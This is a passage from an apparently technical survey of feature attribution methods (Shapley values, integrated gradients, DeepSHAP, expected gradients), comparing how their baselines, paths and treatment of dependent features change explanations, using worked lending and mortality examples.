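The zero for x1 comes from averaging over four baselines. With (0, 0) as the only baseline, the Shapley value of x1 is +0.5, because the alternative output was low. With (0, 1) it is −0.5, because the alternative output was high. The other two baselines give 0. Viewed separately, the four results show that x1 matters and that its effect depends on the baseline.

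Whether relevance is the right standard depends on what the user wants to know. One of Huang and Marques-Silva's own examples can be read as a lending rule in which a bank approves existing customers who pass an income check and new customers who have a guarantor. An existing customer with a guarantor fails the income check and is refused. Being an existing customer and failing the check are together enough for refusal, so the guarantor is irrelevant. If all combinations of the three features are equally likely, the Shapley values are −3/8 for the income check, −1/4 for being an existing customer and +1/8 for the guarantor.

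The applicant could fairly say that the guarantor made no difference, since the bank never considers one for existing customers. But the +1/8 is also meaningful, because having a guarantor counts in a person's favour compared with other applicants, some of whom are new customers. The logical definition leaves out anything that only counts against the decision, while an attribution can include it as an offsetting entry, like the four favourable entries in the first refused applicant's table.

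The definition has other problems. It covers every combination of values, so a single record that could never occur can make a feature relevant. For a numerical output, someone must also decide how large a change counts as a different prediction. The examples prove that a feature with an attribution of zero can still be important in the logical sense, but not that the attributions divide up the difference incorrectly.

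### Corrected scores

Huang and Marques-Silva at first called for a different measure of importance. In *The Explanation Game* (2025), written with Létoffé, they argue instead for keeping the Shapley value and changing the game. In the new game, v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the table above, x1 then gets 1 and x2 gets 0. In the lending example, being an existing customer and failing the income check get 1/2 each, and the guarantor gets 0.

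These scores give every irrelevant feature zero, but they sum to 1 rather than to the gap between two predictions. They have no negative values, so they can't show whether a feature counted for or against the applicant. They are also hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple types of classifier, so no efficient general method is known or expected. Any score that gives zero to exactly the irrelevant features is hard to compute for the same reason.

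For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues' program, nuSHAP, therefore checks the guarantee only on a sample of records, which weakens it considerably. If no other record in the sample has exactly the applicant's income, income alone counts as sufficient, because there is no other record to test it against.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0 on handwritten digits to 0.84 on the small Iris dataset. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two, which fits most of the larger datasets but not Iris. The comparison can't show which ranking is better, because the two scores measure different things.

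### Attributions as answers about a baseline

Defenders of attributions reply that the critics are asking the wrong question. Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly proposed in 2019 that an attribution answers "why this prediction and not the one for the reference input?" On this reading, the attribution of 1 is correct for both f and g, because moving x from 0 to 1 raised the output by 1 in both models. A refused applicant who asks why 50 others passed is asking this kind of question.

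The theorem doesn't apply to this use of attributions. It also doesn't apply when the baseline is inside the neighbourhood of interest, because that violates its second assumption. Choosing such a baseline brings the comparison closer to the user's question. If the baseline is 1.1 and the input is 1, the attribution is −0.1 for f and +0.065 for g, which correctly shows that f is higher at 1.1 than at 1 and g is lower.

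With several features, however, the user can't tell from an attribution how changing one of them would affect the output, even when the change returns it to its baseline value. In the two-feature example, returning x2 from 1 to 0 raises the output by 1, from 2 to 3, yet the attribution of x2 was −1/2 or −2/3, depending on the method. As Kumar and colleagues note, the effect of that single change is only one of the contributions that the Shapley value averages. The contrastive reading therefore supports using attributions to explain the whole difference in output, but not to decide what to change.

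Others would change the attributions themselves. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) rejects completeness as too restrictive, keeps only linearity, and builds explanations of complex models from very simple functions. Sarpong and Commey accept that no method is free of assumptions and want every attribution reported with its reference inputs, path and treatment of absent features. This would tell readers what the numbers measure without changing it.

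### Testing the model directly

For questions about small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs. One extra evaluation of g, at 1.1, shows how the output changes, which the attribution did not show. To find out whether lower card use would help, a lender can change that entry and run the model once for each value of interest. This shows what the model would do with everything else held fixed.

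Testing many features together takes more model evaluations. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels covered by a watermark, and a model whose output can't change faster than its inputs. About 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect, with over 90 percent probability and no false alarms, whether a 5 percent change in the pixels can move the output by more than 1 percent. That is about a tenth of what KernelSHAP uses by default for 20 features and 100 background samples, but it grows exponentially with the number of features tested together.

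Other ready-made explanations have the same problem as attributions. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could be. They proved that SHAP isn't informative when the model could be any decision tree. Gradients aren't informative when the model could be any differentiable function, and neither are *counterfactual explanations*, which show a changed input that would have received a different decision. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that counterfactual explanations also aren't informative for continuous functions unless they come with a guarantee of stability. Without that guarantee, an applicant who learns that an income of $50,000 would have led to approval can't assume that $51,000 would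 too.

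## Straight path or average over orderings

The objections above concern properties that all three methods share. But the methods also give different attributions, even for the same model, input and baseline. One reason is the route each takes from the baseline to the input.

With two features, the baseline and the input are opposite corners of a rectangle. Integrated gradients follows the diagonal between them, so both features change together. The *baseline Shapley value*, in which absent features take their values from one baseline, follows the edges, so one feature changes completely before the other starts. The attribution is the average over both orders. With three features there are six routes along the edges of a box, and with n features there are n! routes.

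KernelSHAP estimates the baseline Shapley value, or its average over a background set, so one can compare the routes one baseline at a time.

### From the edges to the diagonal

Sundararajan and Najmi connect the straight path to the average over orderings by dividing each feature's change into m equal steps and treating each step as a separate feature. The Shapley value then averages over all orderings of the steps, so a path can switch between features many times before reaching the input.

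The model (x1 + x2)³ outputs 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 216 at the input (5, 1). If x1 changes first, it adds 125 and x2 then adds 91. If x2 changes first, it adds 1 and x1 then adds 215. Baseline Shapley averages the two orderings, which gives 170 for x1 and 46 for x2. Integrated gradients instead averages the slopes along the straight path from baseline to input. Both slopes equal 3(6α)², where α goes from 0 to 1, so both average 36. Multiplying by the distances 5 and 1 gives 180 for x1 and 36 for x2.

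Cutting each feature into steps leads from one result to the other:

| Steps per feature | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline Shapley value) | 170 | 46 |
| 2 | 175 | 41 |
| 10 | 179 | 37 |
| 100 | 179.9 | 36.1 |
| Limit (integrated gradients) | 180 | 36 |

A random order of many small steps mixes the two features fairly evenly, just as a long run of coin tosses usually gives close to half heads. Nearly all routes therefore stay close to the diagonal.

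The argument assumes a reasonably smooth model. For max(x1, x2) at (1, 1), integrated gradients is undefined because the diagonal path runs along the kink. The Shapley value of the small steps is still defined, and by symmetry it gives each feature 1/2 for any number of steps.

Integrated gradients is thus also a kind of Shapley value, but it differs from the baseline Shapley value in what counts as a player. The baseline Shapley value treats a debt of $5,000 as one player that is either present or absent, while integrated gradients treats each dollar of the debt as a separate player.

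### When the two agree

If a model only adds up separate effects, as a linear model does, the route makes no difference. The two methods also agree on the product x1 · x2. Its slope in x1 is x2. The edge routes change x1 while x2 is at its baseline value or at its input value, and the diagonal passes evenly through all the values in between. Both averages are the same, so x1 gets

$$(x_1 - x'_1)\,\frac{x_2 + x'_2}{2}$$

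from either method. With a baseline of zero, this is an equal split.

Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, give the example of a firm that buys goods abroad. Its expenditure is the amount bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so expenditure rises by 86. Multiplying each change by the slope at the end point would give 18, 82.5 and 30, which sum to 130.5. The paper's formula for three factors gives about 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, which sum to 86. The straight path and the average over orderings both produce these values.

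More generally, the methods agree on every *multilinear* function, one that is linear in each feature when the others stay fixed, and on any sum of a multilinear and an additive function. This follows from Owen's 1972 formula, which gives a feature's Shapley value as its expected marginal contribution when each other feature is included independently with probability t, averaged over all t from 0 to 1. Geometrically, this is the same as integrating the gradient along the diagonal of the box, using the one multilinear function that matches the model's outputs at the corners.

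For the two-feature example F(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) at (4, 1), this multilinear function is 3·z1 − z1·z2, where z1 and z2 run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. On the diagonal z1 = z2 = t, its slope in z1 is 3 − t, the expected contribution of x1 in Owen's formula.

Owen's construction shows what each method leaves out. The baseline Shapley value depends only on the model's values at the corners, so two models that agree there get the same attributions even if they behave differently in between. Integrated gradients depends on the model's slopes along the diagonal and ignores the other corners.

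The agreement can also save much computation. For a multilinear model with 30 features, the slopes along the diagonal are polynomials of degree at most 29, so Gauss's rule for numerical integration gives the exact Shapley values from 15 gradients. The direct formula needs more than a billion model evaluations.

Few trained networks are multilinear, though. Sun and Sundararajan proved that, for a smooth function, the two methods give the same attributions for every baseline and input only if the function is the sum of a multilinear function and an additive one. For example, (x1 + x2)² is such a sum because it expands to x1² + x2² + 2·x1·x2, but (x1 + x2)³ is not because it contains 3·x1²·x2.

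Integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree on a few more functions if the baseline and input are fixed. Hama, Mase and Owen (2023), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, proved that they agree when a model multiplies the same function of each feature, once every feature is rescaled to run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a baseline of zero, x1²·x2² is such a product, and both methods split it equally between the two features. With baseline (1, 0) and input (2, 1), it is not, and the Shapley value of x1 is 1.5 while integrated gradients gives it 1.17. Hama and colleagues describe the interactions covered by their result as quite special.

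One variant of the Shapley value averages only over observed records that resemble the one under study, and the work needed to compute it exactly grows exponentially with the number of features. Hama and colleagues approximate it by filling in the space between the corners of the box with a smooth function and integrating that function's gradient. They prove that with many features the function is close to multilinear over most of the box, and they apply the method to chemical data with 1,024 features.

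### Where the difference comes from

Sun and Sundararajan's proof also contains a formula for the difference when there are two features. It uses the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x1∂x2, the rate at which the slope in x2 changes as x1 moves, which measures how strongly the features interact at a given point. Suppose both features rise from the baseline. The diagonal divides the rectangle into two triangles. Let A be the integral of the mixed derivative over the upper triangle, where x2 is ahead of x1, and B the integral over the lower one. Then, for the attribution of x2,

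$$\text{integrated gradients} - \text{Shapley value} = \tfrac12\,(A - B)$$

For the cube, the mixed derivative is 6(x1 + x2), which gives A = 35 and B = 55. Half the difference is −10, which matches the difference between the two attributions of x2, 36 − 46.

The methods give different attributions when the interaction between features is stronger on one side of the diagonal than on the other. They give the same attributions for a product like x1 · x2, because its interaction is equal on both sides. Curvature in a single feature doesn't cause a difference either, since a term such as x1³ has a mixed derivative of zero.

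In a ReLU network the interaction lies entirely on the kinks, where a unit switches on or off. In the two-feature example, the kink follows the line x1 = 1 + x2 from (1, 0) to (2, 1). To the right of it, the slope in x2 is −1 instead of 0, so each unit of the kink's height contributes −1 to the integral. The diagonal to (4, 1) crosses the kink at a height of 1/3, leaving two thirds of the kink above the diagonal and one third below. So A = −2/3, B = −1/3 and (A − B)/2 = −1/6, which is the gap between the two methods' attributions of x2, −2/3 and −1/2.

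The methods happened to agree at (3, 1) because the diagonal to that input cuts the kink in half. If the baseline is (2, 0) and the input is again (4, 1), the kink only touches a corner of the rectangle, so the model is linear inside it and both methods give 2 and −1. A baseline closer to the input leaves less room for kinks, so it will often reduce the disagreement.

A user can also put a limit on the difference from the four corner outputs, provided the interaction has the same sign throughout the rectangle. The limit is half the size of

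f(x1, x2) − f(x1, x2′) − f(x1′, x2) + f(x1′, x2′).

In the two-feature example this is |2 − 3 − 0 + 0|/2 = 1/2, and the actual difference was 1/6. There is no such simple formula for more than two features, but Sun and Sundararajan's condition for agreement applies to each pair of features with the others held fixed.

### The smaller of two numbers

The minimum of two features reaches the limit. Suppose a lender caps a loan at the lower of what the borrower's income supports (x1) and what the collateral supports (x2). For a borrower with x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, in units of $10,000, the cap is 1. The baseline is (0, 0).

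On the diagonal, x1 is always smaller than x2, so only x1 has a nonzero slope and integrated gradients gives (1, 0). On each edge route, the first feature to change adds nothing because the other is still at zero, and the second adds 1. Averaging over the two orderings gives Shapley values of (1/2, 1/2).

Both answers make sense. Income is the bottleneck, so a little more collateral would not raise the limit, but with no collateral the borrower would get no loan. Sundararajan and colleagues used the same function and input and called a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

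### Proportionality and demand monotonicity

The *proportionality* axiom favours integrated gradients. It applies to models that depend only on the sum of their features, and for the cube of that sum at (5, 1) it requires attributions in a ratio of 5 to 1. Integrated gradients meets this requirement with 180 and 36, but the Shapley values of 170 and 46 do not. Sundararajan and Najmi find the integrated gradients result a bit more principled.

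The axiom comes from average cost pricing, in which everyone pays the same price per unit. According to the paper *Cost sharing*, economists used the Aumann–Shapley method in 1978 to set telephone rates that divided the cost of the service among its users.

There is a good case for proportionality when the features are parts of one total. Suppose a risk score is the cube of an applicant's total debt in thousands of dollars, and the applicant owes $5,000 to one bank and $1,000 to another. The Shapley value of the larger debt is 170. If the credit file listed that debt as five loans of $1,000, each of the six identical features would get 36, so the five loans would total 180. Integrated gradients attributes 180 to the debt whether it is listed as one loan or five.

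Most models, however, do not depend only on a total. Age, income and the number of late payments have no common unit, and the axiom does not directly constrain the attributions for a model that treats them differently. Sun and Sundararajan repeat an objection from the cost-sharing literature that the axiom is not very natural because it covers only some of the possible starting and final values.

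*Demand monotonicity* favours the Shapley value. Under this property, if a model's output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its attribution. The Shapley value satisfies this because each marginal contribution is the output at the feature's actual value minus the output at its baseline value, and raising the actual value cannot lower the first term.

Integrated gradients can violate it, because a change in one feature moves the whole diagonal. Suppose the borrower's income rises enough to support a $40,000 loan, so the input becomes (4, 3). The loan limit rises from $10,000 to $30,000, but the attribution of income falls from $10,000 to zero because collateral is now the smaller number all along the diagonal. The Shapley value of income rises from $5,000 to $15,000.

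Such violations occur only for some functions. Sun and Sundararajan cite a result that the Aumann–Shapley method satisfies demand monotonicity when marginal costs increase, as they do for the cube.

Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, proved that no cost-sharing method that satisfies additivity and the dummy condition can satisfy both proportionality and demand monotonicity. Sundararajan and Najmi used the published version of this work to show that, among methods that satisfy linearity, dummy, symmetry and independence from units, only the baseline Shapley value satisfies demand monotonicity and only integrated gradients satisfies proportionality.

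Their proof turns an attribution problem into two cost-sharing problems. It shifts and flips the features so that the baseline is zero and the input is non-negative, then writes the model as the difference between two non-decreasing functions. But theorems about cost sharing do not carry over directly to networks, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn had to add an axiom to prove the integrated gradients version. The Shapley value result relies on the same reduction, so it may need a similar fix.

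The methods also differ in how they respond to transformed features, which matters more in everyday use because analysts often store a feature on a transformed scale, such as the logarithm of income. Sun and Sundararajan note that the Shapley value stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of a feature's values. Integrated gradients attributions stay the same only under changes of unit and zero point.

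For the model x1²·x2 at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns 2/3 to x1 and 1/3 to x2. If the data contained u = x1² in place of x1, the model would be u·x2 and would make the same predictions, but integrated gradients would assign 1/2 to each feature. The Shapley values are 1/2 for each feature in both cases.

Neither axiom settles the choice for all models. Proportionality is more persuasive when the features are amounts of the same thing and the model adds them up. The case for the Shapley value is stronger for a lender whose features have different units, because Shapley attributions do not change when a feature is replaced by its logarithm. If the model's output can only rise with income, they also let applicants with different incomes compare their explanations without absurd results.

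### Where DeepSHAP falls

DeepSHAP uses neither a straight path nor an average over orderings, because it uses only the network's values at the baseline and the input. Sarpong and Commey observe that one can describe DeepLIFT and the SHAP variants in terms of either games or paths. In the two-feature example, the Rescale rule matched integrated gradients for the network as given. For the equivalent network, it gave 3 and −1, the attributions from the single edge route that changes x1 first.

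DeepSHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values, but the Rescale rule often makes its attributions closer to those of integrated gradients. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and a linear output, the input to each ReLU changes at a constant rate along the straight path from the baseline. The Rescale multiplier therefore equals the ReLU's average slope along that path, and the two methods give identical attributions for any baseline.

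The same holds for any function of a weighted sum. If a network adds x1 and x2 and then cubes the result, the Rescale multiplier at (5, 1) is 216/6 = 36, so DeepSHAP attributes 180 to x1 and 36 to x2, which are not the Shapley values. In deeper networks, the input to a later unit can change nonlinearly or reverse direction along the diagonal, and DeepSHAP may then match neither Integrated Gradients nor the Shapley values.

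## What stands in for a missing feature

Two runs of the same method on the same prediction can also disagree if they start from different reference inputs. A linear model shows why. In their usual form, all three methods give feature i of such a model the attribution

$$\beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

where βᵢ is the coefficient and μᵢ is the feature's value in the baseline, or its average over the background set. Suppose a model of mortality risk subtracts 0.1 for each weekly hour of exercise, and a man exercises for 8 hours. If the people in the background set average 6 hours, exercise gets −0.2. If they are older men who average 3 hours, it gets −0.5.

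### One man, two comparisons

In 2021, Chen and colleagues showed this with a neural network that uses US health survey data to predict whether a person will die within fifteen years. They used DeepSHAP to explain its prediction for an older man, first comparing him with 1,000 people drawn at random from the training data. DeepSHAP attributed much of the prediction to his age and sex, because many of those people were younger or female.

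With 1,000 men over 60 as the background set instead, the weight on sex disappeared, the weight on age shrank and the weight on physical activity rose considerably. The man was active, which sets him apart more from other older men than from the general population.

Both explanations are correct. One explains why his predicted risk differs from that of people in general, and the other explains why it differs from that of men like him, which is what an epidemiologist would more likely ask. The second explanation gives sex zero weight because everyone in the background set matches him on sex, and it would do so even if the model relied heavily on it.

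Chen and colleagues recommend choosing the background set by traits that people can't change. They sorted the training data into eight groups by age and sex, and compared each person with the nearest group. Sundararajan and Najmi similarly suggest that, for loans, a baseline with the applicant's own age would direct the attributions to things the applicant could change, such as a missing high school diploma. That baseline would be useless to an auditor who suspects age discrimination, because it guarantees that age gets no attribution.

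### Zero, mean, single and sampled references

| Reference | What the input is compared with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | A blank, such as a black image or an applicant with no debt | Zero can be a meaningful value, like black, or an impossible one, like an adult's age of zero |
| Mean input | The average of every feature | It may describe nobody, and the model's output for it usually differs from the average output |
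| One real record | One person or image | The result depends on which record the user picks |
| Sample of records | A population, on average | It takes more computation, and opposite effects can cancel in the average |

Whether a zero baseline makes sense depends on how the analyst codes the data. Many analysts standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so zero stands for the mean. In sensor data, however, a run of zeros can itself be a signal. Two studies that both report a zero baseline may therefore have used different references.

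For integrated gradients, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan recommended a baseline where the model's output is close to zero. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, object that an input that looks neutral may not produce such an output, and that several inputs may produce one. On a log-odds scale, an output of zero means that default is as likely as repayment, which isn't neutral.

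The two-feature example, F(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) at (4, 1), shows how much can depend on the choice among baselines with an output of exactly zero:

| Baseline | Integrated gradients and DeepSHAP | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 8/3, −2/3 | 5/2, −1/2 |
| (1, 0) | 3, −1 | 5/2, −1/2 |
| (0, 1) | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

Every pair sums to 2, so completeness can't help to choose between the baselines.

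Liu and colleagues' solution is to start integrated gradients from a set of mixed inputs, in which some features already have their actual values, and average the results. They report better explanations of image models. But the attributions no longer explain the difference in output between the actual input and any reference a user would recognise. In the two-feature example, with (0, 0) as the default input, the average attributions are 1.83 and −0.58, which sum to 1.25 instead of 2. The 0.75 difference is the model's average output on the mixed inputs.

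### Expected gradients

A more common way to avoid relying on a single baseline is to average integrated gradients over a background set. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, called this *expected gradients*. Software libraries also offer it under names such as GradientSHAP. The attribution of feature i is

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\ \alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

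where D is the background set. The software doesn't work through the whole path for each reference input. It draws one reference x′ and one point α on the line at random, computes a single gradient there, and repeats. With 100 reference inputs and 50 steps each, integrated gradients would need 5,000 gradients. Expected gradients needs one per draw, however large the background set is, but the result then has a random error.

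In the two-feature example with background set (0, 0) and (2, 0), a draw that picks (2, 0) always gives attributions of 2 and −1. A draw that picks (0, 0) gives 0 and 0 if its point lies in the first third of the path, and 4 and −1 otherwise. The average over all draws is 2.33 and −0.83, which sums to the required 1.5. No single draw gives attributions with that sum, so checking the sum can reveal too few draws, as it can reveal too few steps in integrated gradients.

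DeepSHAP gave the same attributions as expected gradients for this background set, 2.33 and −0.83. Both methods average single-baseline attributions over a set of references, and their results sum to the same total. They differ only in how they compute the attributions for each reference. For the equivalent network ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)), DeepSHAP's averages change to 2.5 and −1, while those of expected gradients stay the same because that method satisfies implementation invariance.

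*Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings* (2023) describes expected gradients as an approximation of SHAP values. The two match only for models where integrating along the straight path gives the same result as averaging over feature orderings. Here the exact Shapley values are 2.25 and −0.75, and more draws would not bring expected gradients closer to them.

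Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients on 18 benchmark scores for synthetic data. Expected gradients did better on 17, typically by about 2 percent. Many of the scores differ only in how features are masked, so this is weaker evidence than 17 wins in 18 independent tests.

Erion and colleagues designed the method for use during training, where a penalty on the attributions can push a network towards treating neighbouring pixels alike, for example. One draw per example was enough, because the errors average out over many training steps. But *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) found that even in training, a single draw gave lower attribution quality than a method that satisfies the axioms. When explaining one finished prediction, there are no later steps to average out the error, and Erion and colleagues used 100 draws for their pictures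 of attributions.

### Features that depend on each other

There is more than one way to fill in an absent feature, even with the same background set. Suppose an applicant is 20 years old, and a coalition includes the applicant's age but not the age of their oldest account. Interventional replacement takes the account's age from any record in the background set, which could give a 20-year-old an account opened 24 years ago. Conditional replacement uses an account age typical of 20-year-olds.

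Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the consequences with a model that returns its first feature and ignores the second, f(x1, x2) = x1. In the data, the two features are always equal, and each is 1 half the time. At the input (1, 1), the outputs for the four coalitions are:

| Features kept | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
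| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With interventional replacement, x1 gets 0.5 and x2 gets 0. With conditional replacement, each gets 0.25, because knowing x2 reveals x1.

Conditional values shift less credit between features when the correlation is weaker. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* uses the model x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 at (1, 1, 1), where each feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The interventional values are 1, 2 and 3. If x2 and x3 are jointly normal with correlation ρ, working through the orderings gives conditional values of 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. As ρ approaches 1, x2 and x3 get nearly the same credit, even though x3's coefficient is 1.5 times x2's.

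### The case for interventional replacement

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement in 2017 and used interventional replacement as an approximation that is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that interventional replacement is the right definition. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the entries given to the model. A person's age and credit history are related, but someone using the model can change one entry and leave the rest alone. The entries cause the output, so the effect of setting some of them is the average output when the others are drawn from their joint distribution, without conditioning on the entries that were set.

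This breaks the link between the kept features and the absent ones, but not the links among the absent features. Software should therefore take the values of all the absent features from the same record. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a function that multiplies two features, which are both 0 in half the records and both 1 in the other half. The function's average is 0.5 over whole records, but 0.25 if the software draws each feature separately, so the attributions would add up to a different total.

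Sundararajan and Najmi also tried conditional replacement on data from 442 diabetes patients. They fitted a linear model with a lasso to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. Only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement kept nonzero coefficients, so the model ignored the other seven features, including age and sex. Those seven had baseline Shapley values of zero, but conditional replacement gave them nonzero attributions. Someone using conditional replacement to check whether the model uses sex could wrongly conclude that it does.

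Part of this result comes from how they estimated the conditional averages. They averaged the model's output over patients who exactly matched the patient being explained on the kept features. Blood measurements rarely repeat, so keeping even one feature can leave only that patient. If all ten values are unique, whichever feature comes first in an ordering gets the whole difference, and averaging over the orderings gives all ten equal attributions. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data was enough to cause this. Counting patients with similar values as matches helped, but the attributions then depended on how similar the values had to be. A better estimator would change the size of the seven attributions but would not make them all zero. Unused features that correlate with used ones get nonzero attributions even when the conditional distribution is known exactly, as in Janzing and colleagues'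 example.

Janzing and colleagues tested both versions on data from smartphone motion sensors. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four measurements at random and fitted a linear model that predicts one from the other three. They then compared the attributions with each coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, and interventional replacement came closer. However, that product is the interventional Shapley value of a linear model, so the test shows that conditional attributions differ from interventional ones on real data but can't show which definition is better.

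### The case for conditional replacement

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warn in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that KernelSHAP's assumption of independent features "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model. They extended KernelSHAP to estimate conditional distributions, for example by treating the features as jointly normal or by giving more weight to background records that resemble the input. Janzing and colleagues consider this a flawed improvement. The two groups disagree about which values KernelSHAP should estimate, and Aas and colleagues measure error against the conditional values that Lundberg and Lee originally defined.

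Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) go further in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, arguing that a model's output for an impossible input may be meaningless. A network isn't trained on 20-year-olds with 24-year-old accounts, yet interventional attributions include its output for them. With images, the software replaces some of one handwritten digit's pixels with another's, and the result often doesn't look like a digit.

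Frye and colleagues tested this on simulated outliers. Each record had 20 noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1, and in 1 percent of the records the first five readings showed the opposite value. A model identified these outliers perfectly. They counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five readings got the five largest attributions. With interventional replacement, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional replacement did far better, because interventional replacement can splice records with different hidden values. This creates new outliers, so the model's output is high even for coalitions without the five faulty readings.

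Outlier detection is an especially hard case for interventional replacement because the model's task is to react to unusual combinations of feature values. Frye and colleagues also knew the exact distribution of their simulated data. With real data, software has to estimate the distribution, and the estimate can be wrong, as it was for the diabetes patients. One of Frye and colleagues' solutions trains a second network to predict the first model's output from incomplete inputs. Hama and colleagues generally prefer conditional methods, but they would rather avoid this one because the second network may itself need explaining.

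In their other experiment, on discrimination, Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 percent of the data. The average interventional attribution to sex over the dataset fell to zero, while conditional replacement gave similar explanations for both networks.

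Supporters of interventional replacement can defend the zero as correct because changing the entry for sex no longer changes the output. But an auditor would still want to know that the network treats men and women much as before, because its other inputs reveal a person's sex. Hama and colleagues mention redlining, in which a lender discriminates through a stand-in such as neighbourhood, as a reason to credit unused features. Conditional attributions can't show whether a model uses sex directly or through a stand-in, so an audit benefits from both conditional and interventional attributions.

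### Which version suits which purpose

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application, though they favour interventional replacement for most uses because people usually want to explain the model itself. They tested one application of each kind.

For loans, they trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution and set up to ten of them to their average values, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This had to happen because the model's log odds are linear in the features, so a feature's interventional attribution equals the drop in log odds when that feature is set to its average. The result confirms that the ranking suits this purpose, but it is not independent evidence for the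 method.

For their biology example, Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional ones, and both recovered more than a random ordering. They also fitted an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, so interventional attributions spread the credit too, without conditional replacement. A biologist can therefore deal with correlation when choosing the model and avoid estimating a conditional distribution.

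Frye and colleagues give further support for using conditional attributions to study data. They explained a model that predicts LSD use from the use of ten other drugs, and also trained 1,024 separate models, one for each subset of the ten. The average conditional attributions agreed with the average gain in accuracy from adding each drug, but the interventional attributions didn't.

### What the software computes

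| Software | Reference | Treatment of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP in the SHAP library | Background set | Interventional replacement |
| KernelSHAP in the R package shapr | Training data | Conditional replacement |
| DeepSHAP in the SHAP library and Captum | Background set | Approximates interventional replacement |
| Integrated gradients in Captum | One baseline, all zeros by default | None; the path runs straight to the input |
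| Expected gradients | Background set | None; one straight path from each reference |

Of these, only shapr can by design give credit to a feature that the model ignores, though KernelSHAP may also do so through sampling error. Integrated gradients also evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs. With a black baseline, it uses dimmer copies of the whole image, whereas the Shapley value uses images in which some pixels are black and the others unchanged. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the partly black images less realistic. In tabular data, though, the straight path that integrated gradients follows from the baseline to the input can include a person who is halfway between employed and unemployed.

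The names in a publication don't always match the version used. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice "a source of controversy", but lists Aas and Frye with the interventional approach and Sundararajan and Najmi with the conditional one, the reverse of what those researchers advocate. Readers can tell which version was used by checking how the software filled in absent features.

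### Comparing methods fairly

If one method runs with a zero baseline and another with 100 real records, comparing them partly measures the difference in references. In 2021, Chen and colleagues used DeepSHAP to explain the mortality model's predictions for 1,137 older men, with either the general population or older men as the background set. They then replaced the features that received the most weight with the average values of older men and recorded how the prediction changed. The attributions based on older men did substantially better, although the method and the model were the same. However, the replacement values matched one of the background sets, and this kind of problem affects faithfulness scores in general.

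In Sudjianto and Burakov's 2026 credit simulation, changing only the comparison group changed the main reason for one applicant's refusal, though they chose that applicant as an extreme case.

Explaining the log odds instead of the probability can also change which feature appears to be the main reason for a refusal. Suppose a refused applicant has a 50 percent probability of default (log odds of 0), and the background set contains three people. One differs from the applicant only in having no late payment, and has a 0.25 percent probability of default (log odds of −6). The other two differ only in using less of their credit, and each has a 12 percent probability (log odds of −2).

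| Feature | Attribution in log odds | Attribution in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 2.00 | 16.6 |
| Use of credit | 1.33 | 25.4 |

All three methods give these numbers, since only one feature changes in each comparison. Late payment ranks first on the log-odds scale because a difference of 6 is large even when averaged over three people. On the probability scale, the fall from 12 percent to 0.25 percent adds little, so the comparisons with the two people who use less credit contribute more. Chen and colleagues saw the ranking of features change in the same way when they converted a mortality model's attributions from log odds to probability.

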